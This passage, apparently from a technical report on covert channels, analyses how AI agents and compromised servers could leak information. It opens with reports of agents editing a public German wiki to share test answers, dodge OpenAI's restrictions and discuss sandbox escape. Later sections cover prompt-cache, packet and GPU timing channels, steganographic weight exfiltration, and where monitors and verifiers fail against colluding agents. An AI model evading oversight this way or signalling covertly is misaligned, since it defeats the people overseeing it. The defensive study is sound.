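In early September, outside researchers reported that agents had also communicated on the public internet. In *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, Stanciuc (2026) summarizes a Reuters report of more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German programming wiki, in May and June. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* reports that the agents gave themselves 3,700 names. OpenAI had intended to prevent these agents from posting online. In *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, Willison (2026) explains that they were taking a web research test and worked out that they could edit public wikis.

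The agents shared test answers and ways around OpenAI's restrictions. When the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent noticed that they seemed to be working in alphabetical order. It left the others the name of a backup page, which started with "ZZZ" and would therefore be among the last deleted.

OpenAI has acknowledged the activity on the German wiki. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that by September 10, volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. Much of this lacked independent confirmation, and the volunteers had not linked most of the sites to any company. The two confirmed cases both involve OpenAI's models, though Wijk and colleagues mention reports of improvised message boards among other companies' agents. In *Import AI 472*, Clark (2026) expects agents to create their own communication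 systems more often as they become more capable.

Vanderbilt University publicly posts statistics on visits to its website. Fortune (2026) reports that agents requested a single news page tens of thousands of times. The requests wrote the agents' queries about FBI crime data, along with one user's access key, into a log that anyone could read. Requests to read a page had therefore put information where other agents could find it, whether or not any of them looked.

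An agent that is only allowed to read the web can therefore still send messages through it. In a shared resource matrix, the column for reading a web page would need an M for every public log or visitor counter the request might change. OpenAI could have drawn up a matrix for its own copy of Artifactory, but nobody has a specification of every website an agent might visit.

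## Shared prompt caches that leak through response times

AI agents that share no files or package server may still share the computers that run their models. Companies that serve language models run many customers' requests on the same machines and often reuse work from one request to speed up another. Anyone who notices the faster reply can learn something about what another customer sent. This is a timing channel in a shared resource, so it is a good test of whether covert channel analysis still works when the programs at either end are AI models.

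### What a prompt cache stores

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in a prompt, it calculates sets of numbers called keys and values, which it reuses when processing later tokens. In most chat models, these numbers depend only on that token and the ones before it. Two prompts that begin with the same thousand tokens therefore have the same keys and values for those tokens, and a server that saved them from the first prompt can skip calculating them for the second.

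*Governing the KV Cache* (2026) describes how the server finds a match. The server divides each prompt into blocks and computes each block's fingerprint from its tokens and the previous block's fingerprint. For a new prompt, it can reuse saved blocks up to the first one that differs. Because the fingerprint depends only on the text, one customer's prompt can match another's.

A match, or cache hit, shortens the wait for the first token of the answer. In Kemmerer's shared resource matrix, the cache would be marked both M (modify) and R (reference) under the operation of sending a prompt, because the prompt adds blocks to the cache and its response time depends on which blocks are already there. If the security policy forbids two customers from communicating, this operation alone creates a potential covert channel between them.

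### Testing for a shared cache from outside

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 commercial services without access to the providers' software. They used one account as the victim and another as the attacker. To time a cache miss, they sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, which nobody was likely to have sent before. To attempt a cache hit, they sent such a prompt from the victim's account, then sent one with the same first 95% from the attacker's account. They requested only one token of output, so the total response time was the time to the first token. They collected 250 response times for each case, in random order.

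If the two accounts share no cache, both procedures produce only misses, and their response times come from the same distribution. The researchers tested whether the distributions differed with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every time t, the test compares the fraction of replies in each set that arrived within t. Its statistic, D, is the largest difference between the two fractions. They reported a shared cache only if the probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance was below 10⁻⁸, and they used a stricter threshold when they ran several tests on one service.

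"Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs" reports tests of 17 providers in September and October 2024. The researchers first tested for caching within a single account, then between accounts in the same organization, and finally between unrelated customers. They detected caching at 8 providers and sharing between unrelated customers at 7. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini shared caches only within an organization, as the companies had documented. But OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, a model that converts text into numbers, shared its cache between unrelated customers.

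A negative result from this test is weaker evidence than a positive one. DeepSeek's replies included the number of tokens that came from the cache, which confirmed that the prompts were producing hits, but the researchers found no significant difference in response times. The test can therefore prove that a channel exists, but a service may still have a cache even if the test doesn't detect one.

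The researchers reported their findings to the providers in October 2024, and at least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organizations or updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding service before the paper came out.

Gu and colleagues could not use the channel to read an unknown prompt. An attacker would have to guess the prompt one token at a time, and the researchers could not reliably detect a single additional cached token. Each attempt also caches the guess, so a later cache hit may come from the attacker's own earlier request.

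### Gateways that put customers back together

In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) repeated the test on OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025. All three kept unrelated accounts' caches separate when Fahey contacted them directly. But many developers reach these services through a gateway, a company that forwards requests to several providers. The gateway OpenRouter sent its customers' requests under its own credentials, so each provider treated those customers as one organization, and Fahey found that they shared caches at all three. The sharing disappeared when customers supplied their own provider credentials.

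In *KeyPooling*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) found prompt caches shared between OpenRouter accounts for 12 of the 28 model listings they tested. Those 12 carried about a third of the traffic in their sample. The researchers relied mainly on the count of cached tokens that providers include in their replies for billing, so they did not need to time the responses. On one route, they recovered eight consecutive positions of a test secret, which held 16 bits. Extraction, which the earlier audit had failed to achieve, was therefore possible where the service reported cache hits precisely.

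A provider's separation may also be too coarse for a gateway. Anthropic allows up to 100 workspaces per organization on its direct service, so a gateway with more than 100 customers can't keep them all separate unless it adds its own labels to their prompts. Grouping customers together is the same mistake as checking only the first hop in a chain of programs, because the boundary between customers has to extend to the component that holds the shared state.

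### Packet sizes and timing in streamed answers

The timing and size of packets can also leak information to someone who only watches the network. Chat services usually stream an answer as the model produces it, and encryption hides the text but not the length of each packet. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) collected 28 models' encrypted answers to 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and to 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers to recognize the money-laundering topic from packet sizes and timing.

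The paper's score combines how many target conversations a classifier finds with how many of its alarms are correct, with 100% being perfect. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the models. The paper also projects performance when only one conversation in 10,000 is about the target topic. For 17 models, the classifier could find a fifth of the target conversations without a false alarm. This projection is fragile because one false alarm would have cut the projected share of correct alarms from 100% to about 19%, even if the test had included all 11,716 unrelated questions.

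The researchers tried three countermeasures on GPT-4o mini, which was unusually resistant to them:

| Countermeasure | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Adding text of random length to each packet | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Sending tokens in groups of five | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Inserting fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% |

For most of the other models tested, sending tokens in groups of five removed most of the risk. Adding fake packets typically doubled or tripled the traffic.

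OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while some other providers declined to. According to *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft's blog post about the research, OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure service add a field of random text to each streamed chunk, and Mistral uses a similar field. Microsoft considers the attack no longer a practical risk on Azure. The main experiment gives this some support. The classifier scored 93.4% on one service without the fix, but if one conversation in 10,000 were a target and the classifier had to find a tenth of the targets, only 2.3% of its alarms would be correct.

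Later classifiers may do better. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) concludes that a defence has to shape the whole pattern of traffic, because masking one feature leaves other features that vary with it.

### When the sender cooperates

In these studies, the person whose data leaks does not know it is leaking. Two cooperating agents could use the same effects more easily. To signal through the prompt cache, they could agree on long texts in advance, so the receiver would not have to guess any tokens. An agent could also signal to an accomplice watching the network by varying the length of what it writes in a streamed answer. Random padding that confuses a topic classifier would only slow this signaling down.

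*A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured both uses of one leak. Cloud companies may give each customer a separate GPU, the processor that runs the model, but several GPUs in a server can share a controller for the main memory. A program on one GPU can time its own memory reads, which slow down when another GPU moves data across many pages of memory. This leak closely resembles the bus channel in the VAX kernel.

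As a side channel, the delays revealed the length of another customer's answers with a correlation of 0.99 and, for models that give short refusals, whether the model had refused. But the analysis failed on about a third of new victim processes because it could not separate one answer from the next. A production system that moved data in short bursts did not leak measurably. With a cooperating sender on the other GPU, Song and colleagues achieved 20 bits per second with almost no errors. Placing the two customers on separate memory controllers nearly eliminated the signal.

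### An illustrative capacity estimate

The classical formulas can give a rough rate for a covert channel through a prompt cache. The following calculation is only an illustration, based on response times that Fahey measured on Fireworks through OpenRouter. A miss took 0.428 seconds on average and a hit 0.386. Suppose the sender submits an agreed prompt for a 1 and does nothing for a 0, and the receiver then submits the same prompt. If 0s and 1s are equally common, the sender needs 0.214 seconds per bit on average and the receiver 0.407. The two do not take turns on one processor, so the Tsai–Gligor formula needs no time for context switches:

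B = 1 / (0.407 + 0.214) ≈ 1.6 bits per second

This assumes that the receiver reads every bit correctly, but the times for hits and misses overlap. With 250 samples of each kind, the p-value of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is roughly e^(−250D²), where D is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. The p-value for Fireworks was about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵, so D was about 0.36. A receiver using the best cut-off time would therefore classify about 68% of replies correctly. If both kinds of error are equally likely, each reply carries 1 − H(0.32), or about 0.1 bits, where H is the binary entropy function, and the rate falls to about 0.15 bits per second.

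Prompt caches show why evaluators did not let developers count on noise. In the same study, Groq's replies reported the number of cached tokens, so a receiver there would not need to measure time. Noise from other customers' load is also unreliable protection. Abu Bakar (2026), in *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, found that two competing workloads cut the difference between hits and misses from 0.78 standard deviations to 0.21. But Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, measured how a hit affected other requests waiting behind it. On a server running at up to half its capacity, they could still tell almost perfectly from a single attempt whether a text of 256 tokens or more was in the cache.

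The calculation also considers only one prompt at a time. A hundred prompts in parallel would carry about 160 bits per second without noise, which is above the Orange Book's figure for a high rate. The number of requests the provider accepts then limits the rate. If the receiver may send 600 requests a minute and each reply reveals at most b bits, it cannot receive more than 10b bits per second through those replies. b can be more than 1 if replies include a count of cached tokens, because the count shows how much of the prompt matched.

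As in the classical analysis, this limit does not depend on who or what chose the prompts, so the provider can calculate it without knowing how two agents encode their messages or whether they are communicating at all. The limit covers only this channel. An outsider who does not know how the provider's system works can only test the limit, not calculate it.

### Separate caches and delayed replies

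The simplest remedy is to give each customer a separate cache. Gu and colleagues expect this to keep much of the benefit of caching, because prompts from different customers rarely share long openings. AI agents are an exception, since many of their prompts begin with the same public instructions. Sun and colleagues modeled a design that shares these instructions and separates only the text after them, and estimated that it would raise costs by 1.7% to 2.5%. This design protects private text from an eavesdropper. However, a cooperating sender could still signal by choosing which public text to cache, so a policy that forbids all communication would have to separate the public text too.

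Some designs keep the shared cache and disguise the hits. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) reports that full separation raised the median wait for the first token by about 45% on one model under moderate load. Its system instead counts how many different continuations customers try after a sensitive opening. When the count passes a limit, the system delays the whole answer so that a hit looks like a miss, while the GPU carries on with other work. This cut the success rate of three known attacks to nearly that of random guessing. But the count works because an eavesdropper has to try many continuations. Two agents that agreed on their texts in advance would not need to, so they might never reach the limit.

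Delaying the reply to a cache hit also doesn't undo the GPU time that the hit saved. Sun and Xiao explain that a server works through waiting requests in steps, so when a hit removes some of the work, the requests behind it finish sooner. An attacker can detect this by timing other requests of its own. Even when the researchers assumed that the hit's own reply looked exactly like a miss, one attempt usually revealed whether the text was in the cache. Random delays, the approach behind fuzzy time, hid most of the signal only when they averaged 9 to 16 times the time saved, which added between 0.15 and 4.9 seconds to every reply.

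Sun and Xiao use noninterference to prove a more general limit. A customer receives only the service's replies and the associated records, such as bills. If another customer's cached text improves any of these, the improvement leaks information. Without leakage, an ordinary customer cannot benefit from text that others put in the cache, and only the provider can keep the savings.

A provider can hide cache hits between customers by releasing every reply on a schedule that those hits do not affect. The server runs a simulated copy of its scheduler that counts such hits as misses, and it holds each reply until the copy would have released it. Because the provider doesn't know exactly how long the skipped work would have taken, it has to allow for the longest plausible time in every step that might contain a hit. By the paper's estimate, this waiting could use up the time saved by one hit of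 1,024 tokens within 0.4 to 50 seconds on a busy server, and it continues even without more hits. The researchers recommend separate caches for providers that need isolation.

Streamed answers allow a similar choice. Sending packets of equal size at a constant rate would hide the pattern well, but it would use more bandwidth and delay the text. *AgenticOS* (2026), a proposed operating system for agents, releases external requests in fixed time windows and pads structured outputs to fixed-size blocks. Its designers expect these measures, together with rate limits, to leave slow channels that operators can model and monitor. For example, an agent could still signal by choosing between two acceptable summaries.

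### Time protection in seL4

The operating system can apply the same principles to the hardware. *Time Protection* describes a version of seL4, a small operating system kernel with a mathematical proof that its own data cannot serve as a storage channel. This version divides large shared caches between security domains, which are groups of programs that the policy keeps apart. It also empties the small caches inside each processor core when it switches domains, and gives each domain its own copy of the kernel.

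Emptying a cache takes longer if the previous program changed more of its contents, which would create another timing channel. The system therefore waits until a fixed time has passed before it starts the next domain. According to *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019), the system's designer sets this time, and it must be long enough for the slowest possible case.

The researchers measured how many bits a receiver could learn from each symbol, with and without protection:

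| Channel | Unprotected | Protected | Leak still detectable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared kernel code, x86 processor | 0.79 bits | 0.0006 bits | Yes |
| First-level data cache, x86 processor | 4.0 bits | 0.0006 bits | No |
| Second-level cache, x86 processor | 2.7 bits | 0.05 bits | Yes |
| Time to empty the cache, Arm processor | 1.4 bits | 0.016 bits | No |

The kernel-code channel originally carried 395 bits per second, sending one symbol every 2 milliseconds. At the same symbol rate, the protected version would carry about 0.3 bits per second. *Time Protection* treats this as negligible, though the Orange Book's guideline would still call for auditing it.

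The protection had little effect on speed. Dividing the caches slowed most benchmark programs by less than 2% on the x86 processor and less than 1% on the Arm processor. The fixed switching time added at most about 0.7%. Some programs ran faster because other programs could no longer push their data out of the cache.

To confine a program that might leak deliberately, the design allows only one domain to run at once, because the researchers thought that hardware of the time probably could not close the channel through a shared memory bus. A server whose GPUs work for different customers simultaneously does not meet this condition. seL4 also would not separate the entries in a prompt cache that one serving program keeps for all its customers, so that program would have to apply its own version of the same measures.

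These guarantees also depend on knowing everything that can affect timing. The leak that remained in the second-level cache probably came from a prefetcher, a part of the processor that predicts which data a program will need. Software could not fully reset it. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) describes a formal model of time protection that assumes the system can empty or divide all such state. For AI services, Sun and Xiao assume that the time for each step depends on the amount of text, not its content. Their proofs therefore exclude mixture-of-experts models, which route tokens through different parts of the network according to content. In these models, the learned network is part of the shared machine, so an analyst would need to know how its routing affects the time each step takes.

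## Model weights leaving through ordinary outputs, and how to cap the rate

A company that serves a language model can separate its customers' caches and send replies on a fixed schedule, but it still has to send replies, and those can carry hidden data. Suppose an intruder controls an inference server, the machine that runs the model. The server holds the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that anyone would need to run a copy. The intruder could hide a few bits of the weights in each reply, and an accomplice with an ordinary account could collect the replies and reassemble the weights.

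Like Lampson's bill, each answer from a model is a permitted message that can hide another. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) analyzes how an attacker could hide model weights in these answers. It helps the defender that the weights are very large and the server's work is predictable. But customers expect to make enormous numbers of requests, so a provider can't simply cut the traffic. The researchers want to force the attacker either to leak fast enough to set off an alarm or to leak so slowly that the model is obsolete before the copy is complete.

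### Why text has room for hidden bits

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the server picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose that after "The weather today is" the model gives "warm" 60%, "mild" 30% and "wet" 10%. All three make a normal sentence, and a reader cannot tell which one a random draw would have produced. A compromised server can use secret data to influence the pick.

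The entropy of the distribution limits how much the pick can carry. It is 1.30 bits in this example, so a server that uses each word as often as an honest one would can convey at most 1.30 bits per pick on average. The same limit applies to whole answers. *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) measures a hiding scheme's efficiency by the mutual information between the hidden message and the text that carries it. That mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the text, which equals the entropy of honest text if the two have exactly the same statistics. *Capacity of Steganographic Channels* (2008) derives the same limit and shows that it is the capacity when there is no noise. A story therefore has more room for hidden bits than an answer that quotes a statute, because each word of the quotation is almost certain once the model has started it.

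A server that ignored the statistics could send far more. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, each freely chosen token carries log₂ 131,072 = 17 bits, but the answers would be gibberish. Simple filters can catch this by checking for suspicious patterns, such as long strings of digits, or by measuring how improbable the text is under a reference model. Rinberg and colleagues consider such filters an easy first defence that a careful intruder can get past by choosing only plausible tokens.

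### What a warden can detect

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the warden's task in Simmons' prisoners' problem as a statistical test. The warden sees a message and has to decide whether it came from P_C, the distribution of innocent messages, or P_S, the distribution of messages with something hidden in them. Cachin measures the difference between the two by their relative entropy:

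D(P_C‖P_S) = Σ P_C(x) log₂ (P_C(x) / P_S(x))

where the sum runs over all possible messages x. The relative entropy is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Cachin calls a hiding system ε-secure if D is at most ε, and perfectly secure if D is zero.

The warden can make two kinds of mistake. Let α be the probability that he accuses an innocent sender and β the probability that he misses a hidden message. For an ε-secure system, every possible decision rule satisfies

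α log₂(α / (1 − β)) + (1 − α) log₂((1 − α) / β) ≤ ε

If the warden never accuses an innocent sender, this reduces to β ≥ 2^(−ε), so he misses at least 93% of hidden messages when ε is 0.1. When ε is zero, α and β must add up to 1, so he does no better than guessing without reading the message.

An imperfect system becomes easier to detect the more the prisoners use it, but extra messages do not help the warden detect a perfectly secure one. Over n independent messages, the bound on this cautious warden's chance of overlooking a guilty sender falls to 2^(−nε), so with ε at 0.1 and 100 messages, that chance might be only one in a thousand.

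Cachin cautioned that these results depend on how accurately innocent messages are modeled. Encrypted text is perfectly secure if innocent messages are random bits, but no warden would let prisoners exchange random bits. Nobody knows the true distribution of the letters people write. A language model solves this problem for the sender because it calculates the distribution of its own honest output at every step.

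Researchers have since built systems that come close to both limits. The method in *A High-Capacity and Secure Disambiguation Algorithm for Neural Linguistic Steganography* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) consistently approached the maximum capacity for schemes of its kind in tests on English and Chinese text. Its security guarantee is slightly weaker than Cachin's because it covers only wardens with realistic computing power. Rinberg and colleagues also restate a 2002 theorem by Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, which shows that for any practical test of the text, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there is a hiding scheme that the test flags hardly more often than it flags honest messages. The theorem does not guarantee that this scheme runs quickly.

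### Recomputing the answers

These limits apply to a warden who has only the text and the probabilities behind it. A provider can know more, because the server computes its random picks from a starting number called a seed. With the same weights, prompt and seed, an honest server should pick the same tokens every time. Cachin's framework allows for outside information that all parties have, such as the day's weather, and the seed can serve as such information. An answer that looks ordinary among all those the model could have given may still be wrong for its seed.

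Rinberg and colleagues use this in a procedure they call inference verification:

1. A separate server logs every prompt and answer, along with the seed and the version of the model.
2. An isolated verification server takes a random sample from the log, which the intruder must not be able to predict.
3. It runs each prompt and answer together through a trusted copy of the model, which gives the probabilities at every position in a single pass.
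4. It uses the seed to work out which token an honest server would have picked at each position.
5. It scores each token the server sent by how likely an honest server was to send it, allowing for small numerical errors.
6. Security staff investigate when too many tokens have poor scores.

The verifier processes the finished answer in a single pass rather than writing its own to compare, because the two texts would diverge after one different token. Processing a finished answer is also typically 3 to 10 times faster than writing one.

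Honest servers sometimes produce different tokens from the same input because computers round the results of their calculations. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and the order depends on how busy the server is. If two tokens are almost tied, this can swap them. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) found that over 98% of tokens matched exactly, and that the rest usually had only two or three alternatives. The match rate depends on server conditions. Rinberg's team sent one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed and found a single continuation at about 95% of points in the resulting texts. On their own machine, with a Llama model, the figure was 99.8%.

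An intruder who wants to avoid detection has to hide the data in these disagreements. If the verifier would accept any token in a set Aₜ at position t, the choice carries at most log₂|Aₜ| bits, which is zero for one acceptable token and one bit for two. The sum over all positions bounds the leak for any code the intruder might use. The verifier doesn't need to understand what the weights mean, because it can check outputs against the trusted copy of the model.

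The scores are imperfect, and about 0.1% of honest tokens received the worst possible one. The researchers therefore added a second check, on whether a token is among the model's likeliest choices before the random numbers come in. With a cut-off at the top eight, the combined rule has three classes:

| Class | Score | Among the eight likeliest? | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Acceptable | Either | log₂ of the number of acceptable tokens |
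| Suspicious | Poor | Yes | 3 bits |
| Dangerous | Poor | No | About 17 bits |

### How much room remains

Rinberg and colleagues tested four open-weight models from the Llama and Qwen families on 500 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, with answers of up to 500 tokens. On the largest model, the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-30B-A3B, verification cut the information that could escape to less than 0.5% of the amount possible without it. They estimate that stealing one terabyte of weights from a system that sends out a terabyte of text a day would then take more than 200 days instead of about one.

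The paper gives two false-alarm rates for this result, below 1% in the abstract and 0.01% in the list of contributions. In answers of 500 tokens, a 1% rate would mean five false alarms per answer, and a 0.01% rate would mean one in every 20 answers.

The 0.5% is a share of the maximum of about 17 bits per token, not of the entropy of normal text. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) converts it to about 0.1 bits per token. Verification therefore slows an intruder by a factor of 200 only if the intruder would otherwise send gibberish, which a simple filter would have caught. It would slow an intruder who hid 1 bit per token in natural text only about tenfold.

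The true leak may also be smaller than the bound, since an intruder would need to exploit every acceptable alternative to reach it. Rinberg's team derived a tighter limit for when the accomplice does not know the seed and the intruder has no time to search through many possible answers. If 2% of positions have two acceptable tokens and the rest have one, the limit is just over 0.02 bits per token. They warn that this calculation is simplified, and that an intruder might find prompts that produce more positions with multiple acceptable tokens.

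*Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (Kezins, 2026) confirmed the concern about prompts by finding that, when the attacker controlled them, the slowdown in exfiltration fell to between 60 and 118 times across six models. Thresholds that a provider calibrates on ordinary conversations may therefore be too loose.

Verification also depends on a trusted base. The verification server must be honest and the log complete, and the intruder must not control the seeds, because choosing a seed is another way to choose the text. Rinberg's team assume that the server has no side channels, so their analysis does not cover leaks through the timing of replies or the size of packets. Cankaya and colleagues have designed, but not built, a gateway for a data centre's outside connections that would address some of these gaps. It would record a fingerprint of all traffic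 for later checks, rewrite the free fields in network headers and control the timing of packets.

Verification cannot catch a leak that originates in the model itself, because the trusted copy would generate the same tokens. The method detects tampering with the server, but it would miss two agents that collude through text generated on untampered servers.

### Pooling evidence from many answers

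Rinberg's team left open how a provider should combine the scores of many tokens. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) showed on four models that applying a single alarm rule to every token works poorly. Only 0.4% to 1.75% of honest tokens failed to match, but 41% to 87% of honest answers contained at least one mismatch. The researchers also tested the three-class rule as an alarm that went off at the first dangerous token. In one comparison, within 250 answers, it had gone off for every honest server but missed every attack by an intruder who did not know the seed. The attack used only likely tokens, which are classified as suspicious rather than dangerous, while numerical noise occasionally made an honest token look dangerous.

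Their alternative treats monitoring as a series of bets. The verifier first measures how often honest answers contain a mismatch that is hard to explain by a near-tie. It then starts with a stake of 1 and bets, after each new answer, that such mismatches will occur more often than that. The stake changes by the factor

E = 1 + λ(A − q)

where A is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 otherwise, q is an upper estimate of the honest rate and λ is the size of the bet, which the verifier fixes before seeing the answer. If the server is honest, the bets are fair at best, and the probability that the stake ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200. The researchers allow the same again for errors in estimating q, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitoring continues. The guarantee holds only while the prompts and the serving software resemble those in the calibration.

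This caught every simulated attack by an intruder without the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. An intruder who knows the seed can imitate honest near-ties and is much harder to catch:

| Model | Hidden bits per token | Attacks caught within 250 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.018 | 46% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.010 | 6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.026 | 100% |
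| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.046 | 2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.030 | 0% |

The last two are mixture-of-experts models, whose outputs differed more often between honest runs, making it easier for an attacker to hide data in them. The researchers suspect that small numerical errors send some tokens to different experts, but four models are too few to establish this.

Their figures imply that honest answers from Qwen3-30B-A3B averaged about 280 tokens. If the attacker's answers were as long, 250 of them at 0.030 bits per token would carry about 2,100 bits without raising an alarm. That is a negligible fraction of the model's weights but enough for eight 256-bit encryption keys.

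### A terabyte of weights and a 256-bit key

One terabyte of weights is 8 trillion bits. For a provider that sends out a billion tokens a day, all of them under the intruder's control, the times are:

| Hidden bits per token | Time to leak 1 terabyte | Tokens to leak a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,000 days (22 years) | 256 |
| 0.1 | 80,000 days (219 years) | 2,560 |
| 0.01 | 800,000 days (2,190 years) | 25,600 |

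Even at the lowest rate, leaking the key takes only about 51 answers of 500 tokens each, and the whole service would send that many tokens in just over two seconds. A rate limit that protects a large archive can therefore fail to protect a short secret, as with Gligor's crop images and session keys.

How long the weights take to leak also depends heavily on traffic. Rinberg's example uses a terabyte of text a day, which is about 250 billion tokens if a token averages four bytes. At that volume, one terabyte of weights would take 32 days to leak at 1 bit per token and almost nine years at 0.01 bits per token.

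A thief can also shrink the weights before sending them, which leaves defenders less time to detect the theft. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) assumes that defenders have a probability p of discovering the intruder each day, so a theft that takes T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T. If p is 0.1%, a theft that takes 8,000 days succeeds about 0.03% of the time. If the thief accepts a lower-quality copy that is ten times smaller, the theft takes 800 days and succeeds 45% of the time.

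A cruder defence is to cap the total amount of data a provider sends out. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that a 10-gigabyte cap stops anyone from stealing more than 10 gigabytes, whatever the method. Text compresses well and weights generally do not, so a provider that compresses outgoing text can set a much lower cap without turning customers away. Like a classical capacity limit, the cap works even if the provider doesn't know how the hidden data is encoded. It works for weights because they are so large, but it could not protect a 256-bit secret, since no usable service could send out so little data.

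### A bit budget for an agent's messages

An agent's operator faces a related problem, since the agent may have read confidential files and a hostile web page may have caused it to hide their contents in ordinary messages. Recomputing the messages would not reveal the leak, because the agent's own model chooses the words. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) proposes checking outgoing messages and limiting how many hidden bits each destination can receive. Metere works for Enclawed, whose software includes the system.

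A capacity ledger enforces the limit by giving each destination an allowance of bits that refills at a set rate. A scanner estimates how many bits each message could hide and subtracts them from the destination's allowance. When the allowance runs out, the system delays or cancels further suspicious messages. For example, a string in base64, a common way of writing data as text, can carry 6 bits per character, so a 40-character block uses 240 bits, which would be four minutes' allowance if the operator allowed 1 bit per second. The Orange Book's guideline set a similar limit for each channel, but evaluators calculated the rate once, before the system went into use, while the scanner makes a new estimate for every message.

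Other parts of the system rewrite messages to destroy possible hiding places. They remove invisible characters, standardize spacing and the order of data fields, and replace synonyms with one standard word. Images and sounds go through a similar process unless they carry a digital signature from an approved program. By default, the system makes only the changes that cannot affect what a reader sees and flags the rest for review, because they might damage legitimate messages.

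To test the system, Metere wrote fifteen encoders with matching decoders and measured the mutual information between the encoded and decoded bits. With every defence active, the mutual information was zero for fourteen of the encoders. The other encoder used the average brightness of images, which the system can limit to 3 bits per image but cannot remove without ruining the pictures. With the default settings, the average reduction for text and timing was 60%. Four of the text encoders still delivered their whole message, though the system flagged every attempt.

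These results show that the defences work against the fifteen encoders, but not that the capacity is zero. Such tests give only a lower bound on capacity, as with Hu's test of the memory bus in the VAX kernel. In Metere's own image tests, one setting reduced a simple encoder to chance, but an encoder adapted to that setting recovered every bit. Metere therefore chose a stronger setting and invites others to add encoders to the suite, though nobody can add one for a code that two models have learned and no person knows.

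The scanner has the same weakness. Metere says that its estimates are deliberately too high, which is true for a block of base64. But a message that hides data perfectly in Cachin's sense has the same statistics as an honest message, so no scanner has a basis for giving it a higher estimate. In an optional stage, another language model rephrases each message, which should destroy codes based on wording. A faithful paraphrase would still preserve any code based on which facts the agent chose to mention. Metere left this stage out of the measurements because its output varies from run to run.

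A ledger could give a real upper bound if it counted the full information content of every message. Suppose the operator uses a fixed language model to assign each possible message x a probability P(x), and counts it as −log₂ P(x) bits. The probabilities add up to at most 1, so no more than 2^k different messages can count as k bits or less. An agent with k bits left can therefore choose from at most 2^k messages, so its choice of wording and content cannot convey more than k bits under any code. The timing of messages and the decision whether to send one at all would need separate limits. Honest messages would also count against the limit. At 1 bit per second, a 200-token message with 1 bit of information per token would use up more than three minutes' allowance, whether or not it hid anything.

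## Signals that only a similar model can read

A ledger that counts every bit in a message limits what an agent can send, but it cannot show how much a particular receiver will get out of the message. In an extreme case, lists of random-looking numbers that mean nothing to a person can change the preferences of a model that trains on them, especially if it closely resembles the model that wrote them.

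Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. One language model, the teacher, has a trait such as a love of owls. It writes data that has nothing to do with the trait, and a second model, the student, picks up the trait by training on that data. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely followed the original design:

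1. The researchers give the teacher a system prompt, meaning standing instructions for a conversation, saying that it loves an animal and thinks about it all the time.
2. The teacher continues thousands of short sequences of random numbers.
3. A filter discards any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. The student, a copy of the same model without the instruction, trains on 10,000 of the remaining replies.
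5. The researchers ask the student about its favourite animal in 50 different wordings, 100 times each.

The model Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training, and in as many as 50.4% after training on numbers from a teacher model that loved wolves. But a love of dolphins did not transfer, and the wolf-trained model mentioned wolves in only 12.9% of its answers when the researchers removed the system prompt used during training.

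Nobody instructed the teacher model to hide a message in the numbers or the student model to look for one. Subliminal learning therefore differs even from a side channel, which requires someone trying to obtain information. An analyst using Kemmerer's matrix would immediately find the flow from teacher to student but label it legal, because the student is supposed to train on the numbers. An attacker could still exploit the effect by deliberately planting such data.

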